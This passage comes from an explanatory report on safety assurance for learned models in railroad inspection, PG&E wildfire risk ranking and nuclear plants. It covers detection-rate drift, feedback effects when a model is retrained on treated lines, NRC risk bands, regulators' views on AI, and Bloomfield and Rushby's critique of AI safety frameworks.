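| Machine missed it | 12 | about 8 | about 20 |
| Total | 60 | about 40 | about 100 |

Together the two methods found 92 different defects, so about 8 went undetected. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 92 to 108, which means between 0 and 16 went undetected.

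The estimate assumes that the methods miss defects independently, so that a defect the inspectors overlook is no harder than any other for the machine to find. This assumption fails when both methods tend to miss the same defects. Suppose the track also has 50 patches of soft ground that have not yet moved the rails, and neither method can detect them. The lists still contain 80, 60 and 48 defects, and the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 150 and 58 defects went undetected.

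Sharing information has a similar effect. If inspectors carry the machine's list, they might confirm 72 of its 80 defects and find the same 12 others as before. The estimated total falls to about 93, which suggests that the two methods together missed only one defect, when they still missed 8. Giving inspectors the list is good for safety, and FRA requires railroads to verify every geometry defect on site, but those visits have to be left out of the calculation.

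Methods that look for different things cause the opposite error. If the machine finds 80 geometry defects, inspectors find 60 bad ties and joints, and only 2 defects appear on both lists, the formula gives a meaningless total of 2,400. The comparison therefore has to cover one type of defect at a time. For geometry, routine visual inspection may find too few defects to serve as the second method, since at a ratio of 200 to one the lists would hardly overlap. Inspectors would need to walk the track with measuring tools. For ties, joints and switches, which a geometry system cannot detect, the second method could be a camera system or another inspector who has not read the first one's notes.

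### Keeping enough inspections to notice a decline

A railroad can't tell from a machine's own records that the machine has started to miss more defects. Suppose a line has 3.0 geometry defects per 100 miles. A system that finds 80% of them reports 2.4, which is over FRA's limit, so the railroad must inspect visually twice a week. If a sensor deteriorates and the system finds only 60%, it reports 1.8, which meets the limit, so the railroad can drop to one visual inspection a week.

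The waiver provides some protection against this. Railroads must calibrate their systems and record malfunctions, and FRA can send its own measurement vehicles over the same track. Those vehicles surveyed 188,146 miles in the first eleven months of 2024, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2024). They could expose a faulty sensor on a railroad's vehicle, but they measure much the same things, so they would miss many of the same defects. Site visits to reported defects reveal false alarms but not defects that the system failed to report.

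Independent visual inspections can reveal such a decline, but cutting them removes the data needed to detect it. In the example, the machine found 48 of the inspectors' 60 defects. If its detection rate fell to 60%, it would find about 36 of the next 60, a drop too large to be chance. But if reduced inspections found only 15 defects, the machine would find about 9 of them instead of 12. A machine that still detected 80% of defects would find nine or fewer about 6% of the time, so managers could easily dismiss the result as bad luck.

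Weekly inspections preserve more of this evidence than the cut of about three-quarters in visual inspections that the railroads originally requested. They also limit how long a defect that only a person can see goes unnoticed. If inspections are evenly spaced, the longest wait for the next one is 3.5 days at two a week, 7 days at one a week and about 15 days at two a month. The same trade-off arises when nuclear plants lengthen the intervals between equipment tests.

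Before allowing further cuts to inspections, FRA could require a permanent sample of full inspections. FRA would choose the sections of track at random, because a railroad might otherwise pick its best lines. Inspectors would walk these sections with measuring tools soon after a geometry run, without seeing its results, and someone else would compare the defects found by each method. Some randomly chosen lines would also stay on the twice-weekly schedule. FRA could then compare how advanced tie, joint and switch defects were when inspectors found them under each schedule.

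The sample must be large enough for inspectors to find roughly 62 defects, the number needed to measure a detection rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points. If a line has 2.5 geometry defects per 100 miles and inspectors on foot find 60% of them, they need to walk about 4,100 miles. On a network the size of CSX's waiver territory, one reliable estimate a year would require walking about 8% of the track each month. This would use up part of the saving, and the estimate would still cover only geometry defects.

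## Wildfire risk models at California's electric utilities

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, uses machine learning models to decide where to send its crews first. A broken wire or a branch on a line can start a wildfire, and PG&E has far more line than it can trim around, rebuild or bury in a year. Its models rank lines by risk, and those near the bottom wait longest for work. If the models rank a line too low, its safety margin can shrink for years before a fire reveals the error.

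### How PG&E scores a line

PG&E's *Wildfire Distribution Risk Model Version 4 (WDRM v4) Documentation* (2024) covers the overhead lines that carry power from substations to customers. The model calculates the risk at each location for a fire season that runs from June to November:

risk = chance of an outage × chance that the outage starts a fire × expected damage.

PG&E estimates the first term with 23 models, each for a different cause of failure. Fourteen predict equipment faults, and nine predict contact with trees, animals, vehicles or other objects. Most of the equipment models use gradient tree boosting, the technique Elia chose for its automatic reserve. Their inputs include the equipment's age and rating and the local weather. For fuses, the most useful inputs were estimated age, fuse-link rating and whether the fuse was in a corrosion zone.

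PG&E uses a different method for trees because it learns that a tree has fallen only if it hits a line. This method, maximum entropy modelling, was developed by computer scientists to map where a species is likely to live. The method compares conditions at the places where trees have hit lines with conditions along the whole grid, which PG&E divides into squares 100 metres wide. The number and height of trees that could strike the line matter most. Version 4 added measures of drought, wind direction and the density of the tree canopy.

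A single logistic regression estimates the second term from the type of failure, the weather and the vegetation on the ground. PG&E also tried a more complex method, which predicted about as well but was harder to interpret. According to PG&E's *Distribution Event Probability Models Version 4 (DEPM v4) Documentation* (2024), the data contain 134,241 outages, of which 5,061 (3.8%) started fires. The rate ranges from 0.1% for leaking transformers to 34% for capacitor banks, which help to control voltage.

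A separate model uses simulations by the software company Technosylva and records of past fires to predict the area burned, buildings damaged and probable deaths. PG&E combines these predictions into one score.

PG&E adds up the risk along each of about 11,800 circuit segments. Planners use the results and their own expertise to decide where to install stronger equipment, bury lines, trim trees and replace poles. PG&E also uses the results to help decide which equipment to inspect the following year, and whether to inspect it from the ground or the air.

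### How many ignitions the ranking catches

Planners tend to consider only the riskiest 20% of locations, so PG&E measures what share of actual events happened there, according to its *RaDA Modeling Algorithms and Methodologies Version 1 Documentation* (2024). A random ranking would catch about 20% of them. The shares below follow from PG&E's published scores for predicting ignitions.

| Cause | Ignitions in the data | Share in the top-ranked 20% of locations |
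|---|---|---|
| Electrical faults on poles | 835 | 74% |
| Fallen wires | 553 | 36% |
| Branches | 428 | 69% |
| Tree trunks | 344 | 69% |
| Vehicles | 305 | 45% |
| Capacitor banks | 125 | 28% |

The ranking works well for trees and for electrical faults on poles. It is much weaker for fallen wires, the second largest cause in the table. Almost two-thirds of those ignitions happened at locations outside the top 20%. PG&E could reduce tree fires efficiently by working down the list, but the same approach would miss most fires from fallen wires.

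Future performance may also be worse than these scores suggest. To test the ignition model, PG&E held back a random quarter of the data, so the test events probably came from the same fire seasons as the training events. If one windstorm damages forty lines, about thirty of those failures will be in the training data and ten in the test data. Holding back the latest season would be a harder and more realistic test. PG&E monitors each approved model against actual events, and publishing the results for each season could serve the same purpose.

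### A new version moves the risk

PG&E's risk committee approved version 4 of its wildfire risk model in January 2024, and the company uses it to support its wildfire plan for 2026 to 2028. The model uses equipment records as of 1 January 2023 and relies mostly on failures up to 2022. By the end of the plan, the equipment data will be almost six years old, which is ample time for the equipment and its failure patterns to change.

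Version 4 also spread the risk more widely. Under version 3, 10,000 miles of line accounted for 80% of the modelled risk in the state's high fire-threat districts. For version 4, the documentation gives the figure as 14,400 miles in one place and 14,600 in another. Risk fell in the western Sierra Nevada relative to other areas and rose in the coastal mountains. The main reason was the damage model, which now simulates fires for 24 hours instead of eight and accounts for evacuation and firefighting.

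PG&E says that a new version of its risk model does not make earlier work plans outdated or incorrect, since two versions can predict about equally well overall. This argument is reasonable for tree trimming, because crews can move to different lines the next year, but it is less convincing for burying lines, which is slow, expensive and permanent. A line chosen for burial using version 3 may still have been dangerous, but another line that version 4 ranks higher had to wait.

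A range around each score would help planners judge such changes. If a segment's rank could plausibly be between 200th and 900th, planners can learn little from a move from 300th to 600th. E3, an energy consultancy that reviewed version 4, recommended including uncertainty in the results to make them more stable.

### Who checks the models

Independent review means examination by people who neither built the system nor profit from its use. PG&E's models go through several outside reviews, each covering a different part of the problem.

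California requires electric utilities to file wildfire mitigation plans that address 23 requirements in state law. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, known as Energy Safety, evaluates each plan, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether to ratify its approval. Energy Safety (2024) approved PG&E's update for 2025 but required the utility to show progress on 15 areas for improvement in its next plan.

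PG&E submitted that plan in April 2025. Energy Safety's *2026-28 Base Wildfire Mitigation Plans (WMP)* shows that the agency issued a revision notice on 27 June. The notice listed 12 critical issues that PG&E had to resolve before approval. The agency found that PG&E had not properly represented how it prioritised projects and had not given enough support for its decisions about strengthening lines. Some targets also combined different kinds of work, which would make it hard to tell later how much of each PG&E had done.

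The complaint about priorities concerned the difference between total risk and risk per mile. Suppose a 20-mile segment has a risk score of 40 and a 2-mile segment has a score of 10. The long segment has more total risk, but the short one has 5 points per mile instead of 2, so burying a mile of line there removes more risk. PG&E actually ranked work by risk per mile, and in its response it added a table of the segments with the most risk per mile. The table made the plan easier to check but did not change the model.

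Energy Safety (2026) approved the revised plan on 5 February. It noted that PG&E planned to use machine learning to assess the condition of its equipment and was making progress on its repair backlog. It also told the company to keep working with other utilities on shared standards and methods.

Because a utility may not carry out its approved plan, each one must engage an independent evaluator from a list of firms without conflicts of interest. Energy Safety instructs these evaluators to check whether the utility met its targets and not to rely fully on the utility's own reports. This can catch a utility that falsely claims to have trimmed trees. But if the model put the wrong trees on the list, the utility will still pass the evaluator's check of targets as long as a crew trims every tree listed.

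E3's reviews examine the models more directly. E3 (2022) reviewed the 2021 version's models of equipment failures, vegetation and fire damage, but validating the fire simulations was outside its scope. For version 4, E3 relied on PG&E's documentation and interviews with the company's modelling team and an outside advisory committee E3 had assembled. Those methods can expose poor assumptions, but they cannot replace running the models on new data.

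In the passages PG&E quotes, E3 praised "considerable improvement" between versions and said the company often exceeded requirements. E3 recommended that PG&E justify simplifications in the damage model, use the models to develop transparent budgets and consider the health effects of smoke. PG&E says an earlier outside review helped guide version 3, which added models for transformers, poles, animals and vehicles. For version 4, PG&E worked on three areas in response to action items from the 2023 wildfire plan.

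Utilities influence who reviews their models. San Diego Gas & Electric's wildfire team hired PA Consulting to review the models it uses for planning. E3 said its team had worked extensively on PG&E's system. That experience helps the team understand the models but may also make it less willing to criticise the company. Energy Safety could reduce this problem by choosing the reviewer and charging the utility for the work.

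Regulators can also act on a weak model through cost recovery. Energy Central reported in December 2025 that under a draft commission resolution, utilities' recovery of the cost of burying lines would depend on whether burial outperformed alternatives. Utilities would also have to stay within approved cost and benefit limits and undergo annual audits. Because the estimated benefit depends on the risk score, an error in the model could determine which projects customers pay for.

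The state's Wildfire Safety Advisory Board (2025) looked at whether the work reduces fires. It found no strong overall trend in fires or ignitions from utility equipment, although ignitions had declined in high fire-threat districts. This decline is encouraging because utilities concentrate their work in those districts. However, the board said that limitations in the data hinder independent analysis, and the decline alone does not show whether the rankings, other safety measures or milder weather caused it.

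The rarest and most destructive fires are the hardest to model. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, Energy Safety asked the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board whether utilities' models adequately represented realistic extremes. The board's *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026) describes fires driven by high winds and low humidity after several wet years had produced abundant vegetation. It stresses that whether a model is adequate depends on how the utility uses its results. PG&E does not serve Los Angeles, but its own model covers only June to November and so excludes January fires. PG&E's newer plan adds scenarios for extreme events, and the company intends to extend its failure models to the whole year.

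### Fast-trip settings and slow-growing trees

PG&E can reduce ignitions much faster by changing the settings on its protective devices. Its *Wildfire Mitigation Plan & Related Documents* describes Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings, which turn off the power within a tenth of a second if a device detects a threat. A branch may still hit the line, but the current has less time to start a fire.

PG&E tried the settings on 160 circuits from 28 July to 23 October 2021. By the start of the 2022 fire season, it had made them available on virtually every circuit in the high fire-threat districts. The settings reduce ignitions but cause more outages, so PG&E uses them only when the risk is elevated. It judges this partly from wind forecasts and its Fire Potential Index, a learned model that, according to T&D World, draws on more than 30 years of weather, vegetation and fire records. If the index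 underestimates the danger on a given day, PG&E may leave the settings off.

Fast-trip settings and tree trimming reduce different terms in the risk formula. Trimming reduces the chance that a tree causes an outage, and fast-trip settings reduce the chance that the outage starts a fire. The settings also protect against fires with many other causes. Trees account for about 20% of the ignitions in PG&E's data, so even perfect trimming would not prevent most ignitions.

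But the settings don't keep trees off the lines. Suppose trees hit the lines in one district 10 times a season, and 7% of these contacts, close to the average in PG&E's data, start a fire. The utility introduces settings that prevent 60% of the fires, then spends less on trimming because ignitions have fallen. Tree contacts grow by 10% a year.

| | Tree contacts per season | Ignitions with fast-trip settings on | Ignitions with them off |
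|---|---|---|---|
| First season | 10 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| After 5 years | 16 | 0.45 | 1.13 |
| After 10 years | 26 | 0.73 | 1.82 |

Ignitions fall in the first season, and tree contacts take almost ten years to increase enough to cancel out that reduction. Over that time, the utility becomes more dependent on the settings. By the tenth year, a season without them would bring 2.6 times as many fires as before the utility cut back on trimming.

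In this example, ignitions would be a poor early warning because they average less than one a season. Tree contacts are much more common and rise throughout. A utility that relies on fast-trip settings should track outages caused by trees separately from ignitions, and set the number of these outages at which it will restore the trimming budget. It should compare periods with the same settings, because fast-trip settings cause more outages.

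PG&E's models are not well suited to predicting slow changes in tree health. The company found that years of water shortage, mainly due to climate change, had weakened trees' defences against bark beetles. It added drought measures and a state map of tree deaths to version 4, but acknowledged that the map did not capture tree deaths accurately. It also wants future tree models to follow vegetation from year to year, since the current ones mainly learn where failures happen. People who walk the lines can notice a dying tree before it shows up in any model. In its 2025 revision notice, Energy Safety objected that PG&E had no plan for including its tree removal inventory and focused tree inspections in routine patrols.

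### When successful work makes the model look wrong

PG&E's models affect the data it uses to train and test later versions. If crews strengthen the lines a model ranks as riskiest, those lines start fewer fires, and the ranking will appear to have been wrong.

Suppose a utility has 1,000 segments that would have 100 ignitions in a season without new work, 70 of them on the 200 segments the model ranks as riskiest. Crews treat those 200 segments and prevent 80% of the ignitions there, so 14 remain, along with 30 on the other 800 segments. The share of ignitions in the top 20% of segments falls from 70% to 32%. A reviewer who looked only at that share would conclude that the model had become much worse.

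Retraining can turn this false impression into a real error. If the treated segments had old poles, tall trees and strong winds, and nothing in the data records the treatment, the next model will learn that such conditions are fairly safe and give lower risk scores to untreated segments with the same features. The treated lines may also drop in the ranking and lose the maintenance that kept them safe.

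Capacitor banks may already show a mild version of this problem. PG&E's model for predicting their failures scored 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. PG&E's working theory is that annual inspections make failures harder to predict, presumably because inspectors catch the obvious ones. The model was also trained on only 215 failures, which could explain the low score. Either way, the score would be a bad reason to inspect capacitor banks less often, since they start a fire in about a third of their outages.

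PG&E corrects its training data for fast-trip settings. It estimated their effect by comparing circuits before and after it introduced them, using circuits without the settings to account for other changes. It then adjusts the number of events in a season:

events without the settings = observed events / (1 + f × α),

where f is the fraction of days with the settings on and α is the fractional change they cause. If the settings are on for half the days and prevent 60% of ignitions, α is −0.6, and 7 observed ignitions become 7 / 0.7 = 10.

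This formula is accurate only if ignitions are spread evenly over the season, but PG&E turns the settings on when fires are most likely. Suppose 8 of the 10 ignitions would have happened on days with the settings on. The settings then prevent 4.8, leaving 5.2, and the formula gives only 7.4 instead of 10. The formula also leaves a count of zero unchanged, so if the settings prevented a segment's only ignition, the model's data don't show that the segment was dangerous.

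PG&E considers the correction minor in version 4 because it affects only the 2021 and 2022 seasons, but expects it to matter more as new seasons are added to the data. Trimming presents a similar problem, and PG&E plans to use satellite images from 2016 onwards so that future tree models reflect both growth and trimming.

The first remedy is to record every treatment, including the line's score at the time, the work done and when it was finished. PG&E already keeps some of the necessary history in annual copies of its equipment database, so its model can still use data on a failed transformer after crews replace it. But the records have gaps. PG&E found that a notable portion of failed fuses did not appear on its maps until the year they failed.

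A model can then use treatment as an input. PG&E's model for deciding when to shut off power in dangerous weather already includes fast-trip settings. But since utilities treat the riskiest lines first, treated lines may still start more fires than untreated ones, and a model that doesn't account for this could estimate that treatment increases fire risk. The fair comparison is between treated and untreated lines that had similar risk scores before the work began.

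Utilities can make such comparisons without leaving dangerous lines untreated indefinitely. Crews can't reach every line in the same year, so a utility could randomly choose which of several similarly ranked lines to treat first and compare them with the others until those are treated too. The most urgent repairs would be excluded from the experiment.

Ignitions are so rare that testing whether a treatment prevents them requires many line segments. PG&E's data contain about 600 ignitions per season, or one per segment every 20 years on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that halves ignitions, at the usual 5% significance level, PG&E would need to compare about 940 treated segments with 940 untreated ones for a season. If the treatment halved outages, about 35 segments in each group would be enough to detect that. Storms that cause many outages at once would raise both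 numbers. Outages are therefore the better measure for tree trimming, but fast-trip settings make outages more common, so they have to be judged by ignitions.

Inspections can reveal some of the failures that a safety measure kept from starting fires. After PG&E shuts off power in dangerous weather, it inspects the lines before restoring power. It counts any damage it finds as failures in its training data, even though the lines were carrying no current. Without those records, a model could wrongly rate the windiest places as safe because PG&E had turned off the power there.

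## Nuclear power: limits on added risk, and safety cases for AI

A ranking like PG&E's helps a utility decide where to work first, but it doesn't limit how much risk the utility may add by cutting back elsewhere. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes such limits for nuclear plants. A plant that wants to relax a licence requirement, for example by testing a pump less often, can calculate how much the change would add to the chance of a serious accident, and NRC compares the result with fixed bands. The method is not specific to AI, but NRC could use it to judge a plant's proposal to replace some of its tests with a learned model.

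### How NRC limits added risk

The calculation is a probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, and the safeguards that would then have to fail for the reactor's fuel to be badly damaged. If the plant loses outside power once in 20 years on average, and all the backups fail in 1 of 10,000 such events, this sequence damages the core 5 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. The core damage frequency is the sum of these frequencies over all sequences.

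The current version of Regulatory Guide 1.174, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), gives five principles for judging a change:

1. The change meets current regulations, unless the plant is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It maintains sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with NRC's safety goals.
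5. The plant monitors the effect of the change by measuring performance.

A plant must meet all the principles, so a low calculated risk does not make up for a lost safety margin. To satisfy the third principle, the operator has to show that the plant still meets the approved engineering codes and the limits in its safety analysis. Any revised limits must leave enough margin for uncertainty in the analysis and data.

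The fourth principle is the one with numbers.

| Calculated increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | NRC's approach |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers the change only if the plant can reasonably show that its total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider the change |

A second set of limits, ten times lower, covers accidents that release radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

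A total of 10⁻⁴ is one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. An increase of 10⁻⁶ is too small to observe, since by the rule of three it would take three million reactor-years without an accident to rule it out. The NRC therefore has to calculate it, and the errors in the calculation may be larger than the increase. The NRC treats the boundaries between bands as approximate and reviews a request more closely as the result nears a boundary. Plants must also show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the result.

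The NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Analysts may not know the right value for a failure rate, may not know which model describes an event correctly, or may have left something out. The last kind is the hardest to handle because analysts cannot measure a contribution to risk that they have not analysed. The NRC's example is the effect of an organisation's performance on plant risk, which analysts cannot yet calculate explicitly.

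The NRC acknowledges that it could in theory have let plants drop every measure not needed for adequate protection of the public. It chose to allow only small increases in risk because risk calculations are uncertain and new safety issues keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

### Small increases that add up

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and its operator requests one change a year, each adding 9 × 10⁻⁷. Every request falls in the lowest band. After 20 years the changes have added 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, almost twice the largest increase the NRC would normally consider in a single request.

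NRC deals with this mainly by requiring plants to keep track of the effects of their changes. In a new request, a plant must list the calculated effect of every change it has submitted for approval but not yet included in its risk model. If the result comes close to a limit, the plant must also discuss the cumulative effect of earlier changes and the trend in its core damage frequency. When a plant bundles several changes into one request, NRC compares their combined effect with the same bands. It does not let a plant offset added risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with improvements that help only in unlikely ones, such as earthquakes.

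There is no fixed limit on the total risk added by separate requests over many years. Once an approved change is in the risk model, it becomes part of the baseline for the next request. This resembles the migration Rasmussen described, except that someone has recorded the size of each step. The record protects the plant only if somebody looks at the trend and is willing to refuse a request that would be acceptable by itself.

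The guide also covers only changes that need NRC approval. A plant can adopt an AI tool that reduces unregulated maintenance without asking the NRC first. The plant's risk model is supposed to reflect voluntary changes as well, so the tool's effect should eventually show up in the calculation.

Under the fifth principle, the plant must choose measurements that represent the possible increase in risk and reveal a decline long before it threatens the public. When a part fails, the plant looks for the cause and considers whether similar parts could fail for the same reason. If the analysis is uncertain, the NRC expects the plant to introduce the change in phases. Plants keep the results on site for inspectors and do not have to send them to the NRC, whereas American railroads must report every month under their 2025 waiver. Pooling the results would make it easier to find a weakness in a product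 used at many plants.

### An AI monitor in place of quarterly tests

The following illustration uses invented figures. A standby pump sits idle until an emergency. It develops faults at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one every 11 years, and nobody notices a fault until the next test. On average, the fault occurs halfway between two tests and stays hidden for half the interval, so

share of time unavailable ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2.

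The pump is unavailable about 1.1% of the time with quarterly tests (every 2,190 hours) and 4.4% with yearly tests (every 8,760 hours).

The plant now installs a learned model that monitors the pump's oil level, temperature and electrical readings. If the model promptly catches 80% of faults, only the other 20% wait for a test. Yearly tests would then leave the pump unavailable 0.2 × 4.4% = 0.9% of the time, which is slightly better than before, with a quarter of the tests. But if drift lowers the detection rate to 60%, unavailability rises to 0.4 × 4.4% = 1.8%, which is worse than before. The break-even detection rate is 75%, because missed faults now stay hidden four times as long.

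To compare these figures with the NRC's bands, suppose that once in 10,000 years this pump is the last protection against core damage.

| Arrangement | Pump unavailable | Change in core damage frequency, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly tests, no AI | 1.1% | (baseline) |
| Yearly tests, no AI | 4.4% | +3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Yearly tests, AI catches 80% | 0.9% | −0.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Yearly tests, AI catches 60% | 1.8% | +0.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
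| Quarterly tests, AI catches 80% | 0.2% | −0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last row shows that if the plant kept its quarterly tests, it could use the AI to cut the pump's unavailability by four-fifths. Even if detection fell to 60%, the plant would still be better off than before. Moving to yearly tests gives up most of that improvement in exchange for less work. This may be sensible, but it leaves the promised detection rate only 5 percentage points above the break-even point.

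False alarms also use up that margin. If the model raises four false alarms a year and staff take the pump out of service for 24 hours each time, the pump is unavailable for another 96 hours, or 1.1% of the year. This raises its total unavailability to 2.0%, even though the model still catches 80% of faults.

One pump whose detection drifts adds less than 10⁻⁶, so it stays in the NRC's lowest band. Ten such pumps, each guarding against a different accident, would add 6.6 × 10⁻⁶. Detection might well drift on all ten together if they all depended on one model.

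A shared model is also a problem for pumps that back each other up. If two pumps fail independently, the chance that both are out at once is proportional to the square of the time a fault stays hidden. With 80% detection and yearly tests, this chance is 0.64 times what it was with quarterly tests. With 60% detection, it is 2.56 times as high. The NRC requires plants to check whether a change gives redundant parts a new way to fail from a single cause, and one model monitoring both pumps is an obvious candidate for such a cause.

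The yearly tests will eventually show that detection has fallen, because staff will find more faults that the model missed. But a hundred such pumps develop only about nine faults a year. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop in the detection rate from 80% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, the plant would need about 35 faults, which would take four years.

Staff can learn faster by testing the monitor. They can replay sensor recordings from past faults, but this bypasses the sensors and shows only whether the model still detects known faults, so it cannot replace physical tests. Staff can also create harmless faults on a pump that is already out of service, and the plant could keep some pumps on quarterly tests, as railroads could keep a sample of full inspections. Some faults may not show until the pump has to run. The plant would need to identify these before it relied on the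 80%, since they may be the faults that matter most in an emergency.

### What nuclear regulators have said about AI

The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators doubt that anyone can yet establish a figure like that 80% with the confidence that a safety function requires. They write in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024) that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" within a system. They think testing alone cannot provide significant assurance for most AI systems, because the number of possible internal states is too large. Test results can also become obsolete quickly if the system keeps changing as it receives new data.

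The paper sets no requirements, and acceptance by one of the three regulators does not bind the others. The paper sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without human involvement. If a failure would be serious but people have time to check the output, as when AI helps to design a safety system, they need a robust way to check it. If the AI acts before anyone can check its output, either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the damage.

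The regulators prefer the second option. They suggest restricting the AI's output to a safe range with conventional equipment, or adding a separate system simple enough for engineers to know how it can fail. They say the consequences of failure may sometimes be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify, but that in other cases a failure may be tolerable. For example, an AI that takes over hazardous work in a sealed glove box might have a negligible chance of damaging the box but considerably reduce workers' exposure to radiation.

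One of their examples is a clear case of margin erosion. An operator uses AI to analyse maintenance data for a turbine and decide which tasks to drop. This can add risk even though the turbine is not a safety system. With less maintenance, the turbine may shut down unexpectedly more often, and each shutdown can force the reactor to shut down, which puts an extra demand on its safety systems. If each reactor shutdown of this kind had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage, one more a year would add 10⁻⁶ per year to the core damage frequency, the upper limit of the NRC's lowest band.

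The regulators do not expect nuclear standards written for AI to be ready soon. Until then, they suggest that operators apply the existing standards for software, control rooms and safety systems, identify the gaps, and address each one. A model moved to a new task, such as inspecting a different kind of metal weld, needs a new assessment of the limits of its training data.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has explored these gaps through regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use of AI before anyone asks for permission. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) calls the pilot, run with the Environment Agency, the world's first sandbox in nuclear regulation. Participants studied two applications and wrote mock safety cases for them. One application concerned structural integrity, according to ONR and the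 Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*.

According to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*, the pilot recommended that operators explain what AI offers over traditional technology, understand how reliable it is, and introduce it in phases to build confidence and experience. Phasing is sensible, but a pump monitor's detection rate could begin to fall after it had passed through every phase.

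The Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation* named two possible test cases for a second sandbox: interpreting X-ray images of welds and sorting nuclear waste. ONR published the summary report, *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), in April. In May, ONR (2026) announced that operators could safely pursue a wider range of AI uses than industry had first proposed, within the existing regulatory framework. It identified three areas of learning to share with industry: the skills needed to develop and assess AI, how to provide assurance, and how AI fits into existing safety cases. It is also completing a handbook for future sandboxes.

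ONR's conclusion is compatible with the warning it signed in 2024, because an operator can use a component of unknown reliability if its failure would be harmless or if something else protects the plant. The sandbox did not approve any specific applications, because ONR left those decisions to its normal regulatory process.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report commissioned by ONR, explains why the normal process will be difficult. Developers seldom fully specify how a learned model should behave, and it is hard to trace how the model reaches a decision. Analysts therefore struggle to identify hazards, and testers have no complete specification to test against. Adelard recommends examining the whole system, including the people who supervise it, before the AI component.

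Adelard also distinguishes models trained once, before use, from models that keep learning during operation. The operator of a model that keeps learning would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. An operator can avoid this problem by freezing the model and treating each retrained version as a new one. A plant may also acquire AI-related risks without choosing to, because off-the-shelf products are likely to contain more and more code written by language models.

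The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has run a similar exercise on a subject close to the pump example. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes a report on AI for real-time monitoring of nuclear plants, for which participants from several parts of the nuclear field wrote a mock safety case. Mock safety cases can expose a weak argument before a plant depends on it, but they provide no operating experience. In the United States, the NRC said in 2023 that it expected licence applications involving AI within a few years (*NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications*, Nuclear News, 2023). A later workshop, listed on the NRC's *AI Workshops* page, covers progress on the strategic plan and the agency's own use of AI.

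### Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism of AI assurance

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue that assurance can fail by addressing the wrong risks, by using inadequate methods, or by not communicating its claims to the public. Both have worked for decades on the safety of critical systems and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They mainly criticize the safety frameworks that governments and AI companies have written for the most advanced models. They see these models spreading into narrower applications, where ordinary faults can cause harm without any malicious user.

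Bloomfield and Rushby found that these frameworks relied on weak methods, such as red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. When a test reveals a problem, developers adjust the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse, because the safeguard is the same model that is under suspicion. The frameworks did not mention the usual engineering solution, which is to build the rest of the system to compensate for a component that nobody can fully trust.

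Second, they complain that people draw the system's boundary too narrowly. An algorithm poses no hazard by itself, because harm occurs in the setting where someone uses it. For this reason, American aviation authorities certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software alone.

Aviation also shows that safety work tends to fail when the requirements do not cover a hazard. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, such gaps have caused accidents involving modern aircraft, but a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements never has. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the possibility that one faulty sensor could mislead the flight control software.

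This evidence weakens the case for relying on mathematical proof alone. Bloomfield and Rushby divide safety engineering into eight steps and find that the approach behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme explicitly covers only three: describing the environment, specifying what is safe, and verifying the system. It leaves out the steps they consider most important and most prone to failure, which are identifying hazards, checking that the safety requirements address them, and assembling the overall case. But aviation's good record in verification comes from software that engineers wrote and could review line by line. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that verification is much harder for learned models, so AI developers could easily fail at verification as well as at the omitted steps.

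Their remedy is to follow all eight steps. Engineers would use simple guards to keep the plant in its safe region, as runtime assurance does for a cooling plant. A reactor's protection system already works this way: it monitors a few temperatures, pressures and flows without needing a detailed picture of the core. Engineers would then write a safety case that outsiders can challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby call their stricter approach to safety cases Assurance 2.0. They want assessors to consider how critical the decision is as well as how critical the system is.

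For the standby pump, the main claim might be that the pump is at least as available with yearly tests and an AI monitor as it was with quarterly tests. Several smaller claims would have to support this one.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model promptly catches at least 75% of faults | Results on past faults and on faults that staff create | Some faults appear only when the pump runs |
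| False alarms rarely take the pump out of service | Maintenance records | Staff become more cautious after a missed fault |
| No single weakness hides faults in both pumps | Separate sensors and a conventional alarm on each pump | Both pumps depend on the same model |
| Staff will notice a fall in detection | Regular tests of the monitor | The tests contain only familiar faults |
| The plant can return to quarterly tests | Trained staff and current procedures | A budget cut removes the staff |

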